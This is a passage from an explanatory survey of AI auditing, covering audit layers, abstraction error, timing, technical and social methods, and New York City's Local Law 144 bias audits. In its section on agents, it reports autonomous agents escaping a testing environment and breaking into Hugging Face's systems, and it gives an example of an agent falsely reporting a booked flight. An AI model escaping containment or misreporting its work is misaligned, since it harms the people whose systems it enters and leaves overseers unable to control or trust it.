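Suppose the governance audit records that the developer prohibits using its model to set drug doses, and the model audit finds that the model often gets doses wrong. The application auditor can then check whether the hospital's chatbot refuses questions about doses. If patients still get wrong doses, the chatbot's logs should go back to the developer. The next governance audit should check whether the developer has a procedure for acting on them.

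The layers overlap. A governance auditor may review how the company collected its training data, and a model auditor may search the same data for bias. Mökander and colleagues accept this and say the boundaries could be drawn elsewhere. They also considered adding a layer for governance audits of the companies that build applications, but thought it impractical because there are so many of these companies.

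An audit can also lead people to judge something other than what the auditor tested. In Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products, but Mökander and colleagues cite the study in their discussion of governance audits because the companies' quick improvements suggested that poor risk management had been the main problem.

### Judging a company by one component

Brundage and colleagues warn about this kind of inference. They use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part, or a simplified version, as if it were enough to assess the risk from the whole system or company. An auditor can be right about the part and wrong about the company. They describe four ways in which this happens:

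- **Portfolio blindness.** A frontier developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wide permissions. The auditor may examine the public product, which is often the best controlled.
- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same but the company changes something around it, such as a filter, a tool or the standing instructions. The audit then describes a system that no longer exists.
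- **Safe components in an unsafe assembly.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software links many of its actions together.
- **Mismatched security boundaries.** The public service may be well defended while the stored model is not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the public safeguards.

Their remedy is to make the company as a whole the main unit of analysis. Auditors would examine its models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. The hardware matters partly because unexplained computing use could point to an unannounced training run. Auditors could still audit one component if they explained how their conclusions relate to the rest.

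*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* describes the best-known example of a failure between components, the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter the resulting errors. The paper distinguishes three places where an auditor can look for such failures in AI: between a system's components, between the system and its surroundings, and between several systems. It also cites a study in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system.

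However, examining everything is expensive. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that costs rise with depth, and the higher assurance levels they propose would take years of work. Mökander points out that auditors who test only inputs and outputs do not need the company's cooperation. They can also repeat the test. One audit of search engines used automated users to run the same searches, a design that can track changes over time.

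A narrow audit can also give a good answer to the question it covers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, and then trained other networks to audit them. Each auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers varied how much of the classifier's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make (from 4 to 100) and how large the auditing network was. More queries and a larger network improved the estimates more than access to the inner workings did.

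In a second experiment, with 1,500 classifiers, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. This made inside access decisive. An outsider's fairness test is therefore only as reliable as the answers the company returns. The classifiers had just five inputs, so the results show a pattern to look for in commercial systems but can't be used to estimate how many queries an audit of one would need.

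Repeating a test is useful only if the test stays the same. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people who audit generative AI with the help of AI agents, notes that observed failures might fall because the system improved or because someone changed the program that detects them. It recommends recording the versions of both the auditing tools and the system.

The danger of abstraction error also depends on what the audit finds. If a narrow audit shows that a company's product fails darker-skinned women, the company has a problem whatever its other products do, but an audit that finds no fault supports no conclusion about those other products. A fault found in a component, such as a model, needs more careful interpretation than one found in a product, because a company can control a model's dangerous abilities with safeguards around it.

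Brundage and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against reassuring conclusions about whole companies. It is not a reason to stop auditing components. A classification could deal with much of the problem by recording both what the auditor tested and what the conclusion covers.

### Before, during and after deployment

Birhane and colleagues use three terms for timing. An *ex ante* audit takes place before deployment, an *in media res* audit during repeated rounds of design and limited release, and an *ex post* audit after widespread use. Mökander and colleagues distinguish audits by frequency. A snapshot audit happens once or at regular intervals, whereas a continuous audit monitors a system over time.

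An early audit can prevent harm, but the auditor has to predict how people will use the system, whereas a later audit can measure real effects, some of which will already have hurt people. Even so, Birhane and colleagues found that timing did not seem to be the main influence on an audit's impact. Auditors inside a company may find a problem before launch and fail to persuade managers to act, and companies can ignore outsiders who find it later.

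Rules on how often to audit vary widely. New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would set the frequency according to what is being audited, with occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of a system's day-to-day behaviour.

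"Before" and "after" are also ambiguous when a system has several layers. An audit of the hospital's chatbot before its launch is *ex ante* for the chatbot but *ex post* for the language model underneath, which may already have millions of users. The timing can also be unclear when a developer uses a model internally for months before selling it. An audit's place in the life cycle is unclear until the auditor names the target, so timing and target are not fully independent facets.

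### The stages of an audit

Audits also have internal stages, and Birhane and colleagues describe four. In harms discovery, the auditor decides what to examine and what might be going wrong. In standards identification, the auditor sets the expectations for the target. Performance analysis is the evaluation itself. In the last stage, communication and advocacy, the auditor takes the results to the company, regulators or the public.

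In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues expand the list to seven stages after collecting 390 audit tools and interviewing 35 practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but only 45 for discovering harms. Tools for communicating results and pressing for change were also scarce, so practitioners often adapted existing software or built their own.

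Stages are more useful for describing what a piece of work left out than for sorting complete audits into kinds, because one audit may go through all of them. Birhane and colleagues found that academics concentrated on evaluation and rarely worked on the other stages. Journalists at ProPublica and The Markup often started from tips from the public and published their findings widely, and their audits had the most impact of any group in the survey. But these are two of the most prominent outlets in the field, so the comparison probably overstates the impact of journalists' audits in general.

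### Where AI agents fit

An AI agent is a model that other software runs in a loop, with memory and tools such as a web browser, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), audits of language models focus on the models' capabilities and components and on applications adapted to a particular field. A general-purpose agent fits neither group well because its behaviour depends on more than the model, and it may have no single purpose for a functionality audit to check.

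*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the technology, treats reliability as a property of the combined system of model, tools and coordinating software. A model that makes a serious mistake in 1% of its answers may be tolerable in a chatbot, but an agent with the same error rate per step has a 63% chance of making at least one serious mistake in 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the mistakes are independent. Good safeguards could catch many of these mistakes, and a badly designed tool could add more.

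The software around the model is often called a harness. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that testing an agent also tests its harness, since a restrictive harness can hide what the model can do. It also distinguishes what the agent says from the state of the world at the end of the task. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline has no booking.

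The final state alone does not explain why a task failed. *A²E* (2026), which presents software for auditing agents, points out that the cause could be faulty reasoning, a misused tool, a memory error or a problem in the wider system. Some auditors therefore examine the trace, a record of every step in a run. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a program that does this only after the run has finished. The program scores qualities such as planning, choice of tools and resistance to attack, and gives a separate confidence figure for each score.

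A trace is a new kind of target, narrower than a product. It shows what one agent did on one occasion with one set of tools, so drawing conclusions about the agent in general risks another abstraction error. Traces also become harder to interpret when several agents share a task. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes systems in which one agent divides up a goal and delegates the parts to others, which may delegate again. The whole chain produces the decision, so an auditor could not record it at any single point.

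Existing categories can cover many agents if "product" means a particular combination of model version, harness, tools and permissions. Changing any of these would create a new audit target, and the auditor would have to show that earlier findings still applied. The criteria are a separate problem, because *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that the binding legal frameworks it compares were all completed before agents became common or while they were emerging. An auditor who checks an agent only against the EU's AI Act will therefore cover only part of the risk.

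Agents can also make audits hard to classify by timing. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An audit scheduled for the end of testing would have come too late. Goyal and colleagues report that the break-in did not trigger California's reporting rules for frontier developers, which cover a narrow set of incidents and exclude what a model does during an evaluation. Three outside researchers examined the break-in itself, although events are not among the usual audit targets. They investigated for six days but could not query the main model involved.

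## Technical and social methods

Auditors often describe their methods as technical or social. Technical methods include tests, metrics and the inspection of code or data. Social methods include interviews, workshops, audits in which affected people take part, and ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time observing a community or workplace. People who want to combine the two call the result "sociotechnical".

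Child welfare agencies have been studied in both ways. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, obtained the tool's weights and calculated how it scored different families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) is based on two years of observing how a child welfare agency used algorithms. Most people would call the first study technical and the second social, but the two differ in several ways at once.

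### Three contrasts in one label

An audit method can be called technical or social based on its evidence, what it examines, or who carries it out. The evidence may be quantitative or qualitative. The audit may examine the system itself or the people who build it, use it or live with its decisions. The investigators may be engineers and other specialists or members of the affected groups.

These contrasts are independent. The 2004 résumé experiment used a statistical method to study how employers behaved. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, experiments of this type grew out of a tradition in which researchers often worked with communities, although scholars have argued that later studies drifted away from it. An audit study is therefore technical in its evidence and social in its object, and its investigators can be of either kind.

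The same mixture occurs in Allegheny County, where staff can depart from the tool's recommendations. The ACLU's report on the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, cites a study that compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the tool. The staff's changes reduced the racial gap in the county's decisions about which families to investigate. The study was quantitative but examined how people used the tool, and a test of the algorithm alone would have overestimated that gap.

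### The child-welfare workshops

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops in the United States with 83 people. The participants were families involved with the child welfare system, employees of child welfare agencies, and service providers. Birhane and colleagues class these workshops as an ecosystem audit.

Brown and colleagues mainly found that participants' general distrust of the existing child welfare system contributed significantly to their discomfort with algorithms. If so, a more accurate algorithm would do little to reassure them. The researchers recommend more transparency and better communication.

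The wording of a prediction also mattered. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports that participants approved of offering a young mother services such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat to tell her that mothers like her have a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and as a bigger threat to say 4 in 5. They opposed any mention of a statistical tool when offering her help.

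Chouldechova relates the work to a theory from organisational research that distinguishes four kinds of justice: distributive (whether the decisions are fair), procedural (whether the process is fair), informational (how well someone explains the decisions) and interpersonal (whether people are treated with dignity and respect). An auditor can learn something about distributive justice by comparing a model's error rates by race, but no test of the model would reveal that a mother feels threatened by the way a caseworker describes her risk.

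A workshop, by contrast, can show that a sentence frightens people, and why, but not what share of mothers it would frighten. Distrust of an agency also does not show that its algorithm is bad, since people's trust in a tool may not match its quality.

Families provided much of the evidence in this study, but researchers ran the workshops and reported the results. The study was therefore social in the evidence it used and in what it examined, but less clearly social in who conducted it.

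### Testing a system and its users

In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) use "social" in a different sense. They say a sociotechnical audit must include both an ordinary algorithm audit, which tests the system, and a user audit, in which the auditor changes what people receive from the system and observes how they react.

Lam and colleagues tried this on targeted advertising, which companies justify by claiming that people respond better to advertisements chosen for them personally. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and left them unchanged for the first week. For the second week, the researchers randomly paired the participants and swapped all their advertisements, so each person saw those aimed at the other. Because these were still advertisements that a real person would have received, the swap mainly changed the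 match between advertisement and viewer.

After each week, participants rated advertisements on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Their average interest was 3.89 for advertisements targeted at them and 2.74 for swapped ones. Their average ratings for how well the advertisements represented them were 4.10 and 2.77, respectively. Participants therefore rated the targeted advertisements higher than the swapped ones, but still only about neutral.

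The second survey also showed that participants had started to get used to the swap. Their interest in their partner's advertisements was about 17% higher than before the swap, while interest in their own had barely changed. Lam and colleagues suggest that some of targeting's apparent advantage comes from familiarity, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data. However, interest appeared to drop more among participants who were not white or not men, so ending targeting might affect some groups more than others.

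The finding about familiarity is less secure. Every participant went through the swap, so the study had no control group, and some of the rise could have come from seeing the same advertisements in two surveys. The steady ratings for people's own advertisements count against this explanation but do not rule it out. The extension also worked only in desktop browsers, so participants probably kept seeing their usual advertisements on their phones.

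The "social" half of this audit consisted of rating scales, click counts and significance tests. Lam and colleagues did not interview the participants at length or ask them what the audit should investigate, and they list both as improvements for future work. Their audit and the child-welfare workshops both count as social because they study people, but they have little else in common.

The people in a user audit don't have to be customers, either. Lam and colleagues also count the follow-up to Gender Shades as a sociotechnical audit, because it recorded how the companies that made the software reacted to the first audit.

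*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) combines technical and social methods to audit an AI agent that talks with people to help them reflect. The researchers ran two randomised trials in 2025, one with students and one with a sample matched to the US census. They assigned 222 people to the agent, and 185 of them began at least one conversation. The audit compared the transcripts with the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that told it how to behave. As the title indicates, the agent followed these instructions where compliance could be checked.

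The researchers also linked conversations to surveys that participants completed around the same day, and some participants answered again a month later. The surveys matter because an agent could follow its instructions perfectly without helping its users. Although participants were assigned at random to talk to the agent, how well it followed its instructions varied between conversations for reasons other than chance assignment. If people reported better days after the more compliant conversations, the agent's compliance would be only one possible reason.

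### Audits by users

Sometimes the people affected by a system investigate it themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies how people detect and examine harmful behaviour in systems they already use. It identifies 15 cases through searches of news and social media, then examines four closely using discussion threads, press coverage and academic work.

The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only the man who posted it. He swapped the positions of the two faces and got the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that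 the color of the ties explained the result, so a user swapped McConnell's red tie with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell.

These users were running small controlled experiments. Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before launch, but after the publicity it promised to rely less on the model and give users more control.

Small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid their positive reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forum and attracted a lot of press attention, but the resulting lawsuits failed for lack of scientific evidence. Guests on the hotel site Booking.com had stronger evidence. They found that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. They could not talk to each other on the site, and few people heard about the problem, but Booking.com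 eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

In these two cases, publicity did not depend on the quality of the evidence. Shen and colleagues found their cases largely through publicity, so their study can show that users sometimes discover real faults, but not how often users' suspicions are right.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), later checked the complaints about cropping. They placed random pairs of celebrity photographs from a public database side by side and recorded which person the model rated as more eye-catching. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The model favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. For example, it chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time.

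One user had already run an experiment with 92 trials, in which the model favoured Black faces instead. It used plain white backgrounds, whereas most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones. Yee and colleagues think the model may respond to contrast, which could explain both results, though they call the evidence inconclusive.

Yee and colleagues found less support for a complaint that the software focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photographs of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports jersey. But users had also objected that they could not choose how to crop their own pictures, and comparing groups could not settle that objection. The researchers recommended replacing the automatic crop with something that gave users more control.

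*User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* (Hacohen, 2023) distinguishes user-driven audits, such as the tests on Twitter, from user-assisted audits, such as The Markup's Citizen Browser project, in which users help an outside auditor. Hacohen argues that both are more impartial than other outside audits because they do not depend on information from the company. Both are more independent of the company, but Yelp's critics were not neutral, because their own income was at stake.

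Researchers have since built tools to help users audit generative AI. *WeAudit* (2025) presents one such tool, which its developers tested with users and discussed with people who build AI products. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* proposes a workflow in which AI agents suggest prompts, point out possible failures in the responses and draft the report. A person inspects the responses and thinks about what is harmful in them, and company staff then review the combined findings. Letting an agent suggest the prompts carries a risk, because users are valuable partly for trying things that nobody planned.

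On the three contrasts, the main audits compare as follows:

| Audit | Evidence | Object | Investigators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child-welfare workshops (Brown and colleagues) | Qualitative | People | Researchers, with affected people as participants |
| Swapped advertisements (Lam and colleagues) | Quantitative | System and people | Researchers |
| Users' tests of Twitter's cropping (Shen and colleagues) | Informal experiments | System | Users |
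| Twitter's own test (Yee and colleagues) | Quantitative, with a qualitative critique | System | Company employees |
| Allegheny screening tool (ACLU) | Quantitative | System | Outside researchers |

### Social choices inside a metric

The contrast between quantitative and qualitative evidence is itself less clean than it looks, because someone has to decide what to count. Yee and colleagues use a measure called demographic parity. For two groups *a* and *b*, the model treats *a* unfairly if:

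P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

Here A is a person's group, and R = 1 means that the model's most eye-catching point falls on that person. The slack value ε sets how large a gap the auditor will tolerate. If ε is 0.2, the model fails when it favours one group in at least 55.6% of pairs. If ε is 0.05, it fails at 51.3%. A model that favours white faces in 53% of pairs would pass with ε at 0.2 and fail with ε at 0.05, and statistics can't determine which value is right.

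Yee and colleagues also chose how to define the groups they compared. They converted recorded ancestries into the racial categories of the US census, used only two genders because they had few photographs of anyone else, and dropped the smallest subgroups. They acknowledge that such labels may not match how people want to be represented. The layout of the photographs also affected the results, as the model's preference for white men over Black men reversed when they scored each photograph separately instead of placing two side by side.

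In Allegheny County, similar choices affect which families the county investigates. The tool estimates each child's chance of being removed from home within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. Under the policy that the ACLU examined, a whole household counts as high risk if one person scores at least 18 and one of the children is under 16. The county must then investigate unless a supervisor objects.

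The ACLU describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report to the agency concerns the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the family is labelled high risk because of the eldest's score. In the county's past records, this policy would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap. When the researchers compared children's individual scores instead, the two groups had similar shares at most score levels. An auditor who tested only the individual predictions would have missed most of the disparity.

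The ACLU also retrained the model without data on juvenile probation. The developers had judged the tool by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not. The AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with a probation record that the tool classified as high risk fell by more than 10%. Since the two versions predicted almost equally well, the county had little reason to prefer either on accuracy, and whether to use the data was a policy decision.

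The tool predicts an outcome that the agency itself decides. If a high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation makes removal more likely, the tool helps cause the removals that count as its correct predictions. Anyone who defines an error for such a tool has to judge which removals were justified.

Qualitative evidence can also be structured and quantified. An interviewer can ask everyone the same questions, have two people sort the answers separately and report their agreement as Cohen's kappa. CSDA's *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, a research centre's page on the child-welfare study, describes the study's workshops as structured. Comparing reactions to different wordings of a risk also resembles a user audit as Lam and colleagues define it, because researchers change what people receive and observe how they respond.

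### Why auditors keep the distinction

Despite these problems, auditors have practical reasons to keep the distinction. One is that the methods differ in precision. With 10,000 pairs of photographs, Twitter's employees could estimate the model's preferences to within about one percentage point, whereas 92 trials give a margin of about ten points either way. A workshop doesn't produce this kind of estimate.

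Studying people is also expensive. Lam and colleagues enrolled 402 paid participants and lost almost two-fifths of them before the end, whereas a script that tests a model can run again overnight. Studying people may also be impossible to do ethically. For example, journalists who audited an algorithm used in bail and sentencing could not have asked judges to decide real cases with different versions of it. An auditor who studies real users also loses the control that sock puppets provide.

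Sometimes a study of users would add little. Sweeney did not need to survey anyone to show that the arrest-record advertisements were a problem.

Technical and social methods also require different skills. Auditing the Allegheny tool required retraining a statistical model, while running workshops requires persuading families to speak openly about an agency they may fear. Few people are trained to do both, so a client's request for a "technical audit" at least gives some idea of whom to hire.

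The strongest reason is that the methods reveal different problems. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. After launch, users reported that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A test counts only the errors that someone thought to look for, and the team had not thought of this one. Once users had reported it, measuring how often it happened would have been routine.

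These advantages depend on different distinctions. Precision depends on whether the evidence is quantitative. Cost depends more on whether the audit studies people, which is why Lam and colleagues' audit was expensive even though it used only numbers. Ordinary users, not interviewers, discovered the mislabelled mosques and the cropped faces. "Technical" and "social" are adequate as rough descriptions, but working out what an audit could have missed requires asking separately what evidence it used, what it studied and who investigated.

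## Process audits and outcome audits

An auditor of a hiring tool can check how the vendor built and tested it (process), what scores it gives applicants (output), or who gets interviews and jobs when employers use it (outcome). Output and outcome differ because a low score harms nobody until an employer acts on it, and employers act on scores in different ways. People often treat the two as one category and contrast it with process.

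### Narrow and broad audits

Mökander calls technology-oriented audits narrow and process-oriented audits broad. A narrow audit assesses what a system returns for different inputs, and can show that a model treats two groups differently. A broad audit assesses a company's quality management, meaning its procedures for training staff, assembling data, testing products before release and monitoring them afterwards. It may explain such a difference in treatment, for example by finding that the training data left some people out or that nobody tested for the problem.

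Mökander also calls narrow audits "impact-oriented", which is confusing because they mostly test outputs. Elsewhere in the same article, "impact" means outcome: an "impact audit" investigates the effects of a system's outputs, including how severe and common those effects are. One of his examples of broad auditing, research on how recommender systems affect users and societies over time, is also about outcomes. Both the narrow and broad categories therefore include work on outcomes, although neither definition mentions them.

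Three levels are clearer than two:

| Level | A question about a hiring tool | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Did the vendor test the tool for bias, and could anyone have stopped its release? | Policies, test records, interviews with staff |
| Output | Does the tool give women lower scores than men? | Scores for real or invented applicants |
| Outcome | Do fewer women get interviews or jobs where employers use the tool? | Employers' hiring records |

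A finding at one level may not hold at the next. In Allegheny County, staff deviated from the child welfare tool's recommendations in ways that reduced the racial gap, so the outcomes were less unequal than the tool's outputs.

### Legal, ethical and technical approaches

Mökander also divides audits by the baseline the auditor judges against. Technical approaches assess properties such as accuracy, robustness and safety against specifications or benchmarks. Legal approaches assess compliance with regulations, such as privacy or discrimination law. Ethics-based approaches use voluntary principles to assess what a company ought to do beyond obeying the law. In 2021, for example, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to assess whether its use of AI matched its own published principles.

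Mökander admits that the boundaries are blurry. An auditor usually needs technical methods to show that a system is legal, and an illegal or unreliable system is hard to call ethical. He keeps the division partly because policymakers already use the vocabulary. For example, an expert group that advised the European Commission said AI should be lawful, ethical and technically robust.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "technical", which can describe either the method or the baseline. If it refers only to the baseline, classifying audits by baseline is separate from classifying them as narrow or broad. An auditor can use a legal baseline to judge either a company's procedures or its model's outputs. AstraZeneca's audit used an ethical baseline to examine how the company used AI.

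Some audits still don't clearly fit any category. For example, a company may ask an auditor to check its procedures against a voluntary management standard, which is neither a law nor a set of ethical principles and doesn't specify how any model should perform.

### The calculation in Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is a useful test of the distinction because it requires auditors to report numbers. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in screening people for jobs or promotions. Employers that use such software must get a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants who live in the city. Enforcement began in July 2023.

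For a tool that selects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The next step is a division:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 20% of men and 15% of women move forward, the women's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

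A ratio of 0.75 is below the customary benchmark of 0.8, which comes from the federal four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 does not make 0.8 a pass mark. The enforcing agency's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action whatever the results, although other discrimination laws still apply. In one of the city's worked examples, an audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer could publish that result and comply with Local Law 144.

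An audit compares its target with a criterion. Local Law 144 sets a criterion for the employer, who must get the calculation done, publish it and send the notices, but it sets none for the tool. A city official who enforces the law therefore checks whether the employer followed a procedure, even though that procedure consists of measuring the tool's results.

Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women moved forward (41.2%), compared with 52.2% of white men, so their ratio was 0.789. One more successful applicant would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the summary must still include the group's size and selection rate.

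### Output or outcome?

The impact ratio can measure either, depending on the tool and the data.

Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measures only output. The selection rate is harder to classify because the city's rules define it in two ways. It can be the share of a group that the tool assigns to some category, such as a leadership style, which is also an output. It can also be the share that moves forward in the hiring process, which is an outcome because it records what happened to people after an employer used the tool.

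If a recruiter makes the decision with the tool's advice, this second kind of selection rate also reflects the recruiter's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI audits, notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and measure different things.

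Even when the ratio measures an outcome, it covers only one step. Suppose a company uses three tools in a row, and women pass each one at 0.9 times the rate of men. An audit of each tool would report a ratio above 0.8, but women would pass all three at only about 0.73 (0.9³) times the rate of men.

Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) identified another weakness of scoring rates in their paper *Local Law 144*. An early draft of the rules compared groups' average scores, while the final rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. They argue that neither measure reliably detects bias, because two groups can match on either one while their scores differ in other ways.

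For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 80 out of 100, and 20 of the men and 5 of the women do, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Employers choose different cut-offs, so a single scoring audit can't describe what happens at every cut-off.

The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on pooled results if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose a large employer receives 900 applications from each sex and advances 20% of both, while a small one receives 100 from each and advances 20 men and 10 women. Together they advance 200 of 1,000 men and 190 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. The small employer could post that figure, which is accurate for the two combined, although its own ratio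 is 0.5 and the large employer's is 1.0.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

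About three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. In the rest, the source was unclear. The city sets no requirements for how auditors produce test data, and some audits used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores. Random scores will usually give every large group about the same scoring rate whatever the tool does, so these audits don't measure the tool's outputs or outcomes.

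Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), had 13 distinct reports with 386 ratios, 96% of which exceeded 0.8. Because that figure is a share of ratios rather than audits, it doesn't necessarily contradict the 53%.

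The two findings are compatible because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. A full audit has two ratios for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two, making 23 in total. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits (1 − 0.96²³) would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation shows how a small share of low ratios can affect most audits. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most audits show a possible problem or that almost no ratios do.

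Missing information may matter more than either figure. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were successful, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

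In the city's example, 170 of 390 Black applicants moved forward. The reported impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by the white selection rate of 52%, is 0.84. The race or sex of another 250 applicants was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 66%, depending on how many of them moved forward, and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

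Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might really have been below 0.8. The share was 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones.

Some companies drew stronger conclusions than such data can support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", even in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure.

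### Compliance and enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Those figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have concluded that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

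Employers also have a reason to avoid publishing bad results, since a low ratio could support a discrimination claim. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits overall. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

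In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which itself audits hiring tools under the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), RiskTemplate's guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the city's agency had found one.

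The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit as calling enforcement "ineffective". The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This process audit of a regulator shows that the city missed apparent violations, but not whether any applicant suffered discrimination.

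The agency has since become more active. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new division for research and analytics, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. Such a study could cover outcomes for people at work as well as selection rates, but without a criterion to judge them against, it would be an evaluation rather than an audit.

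### Conformity assessment in the EU

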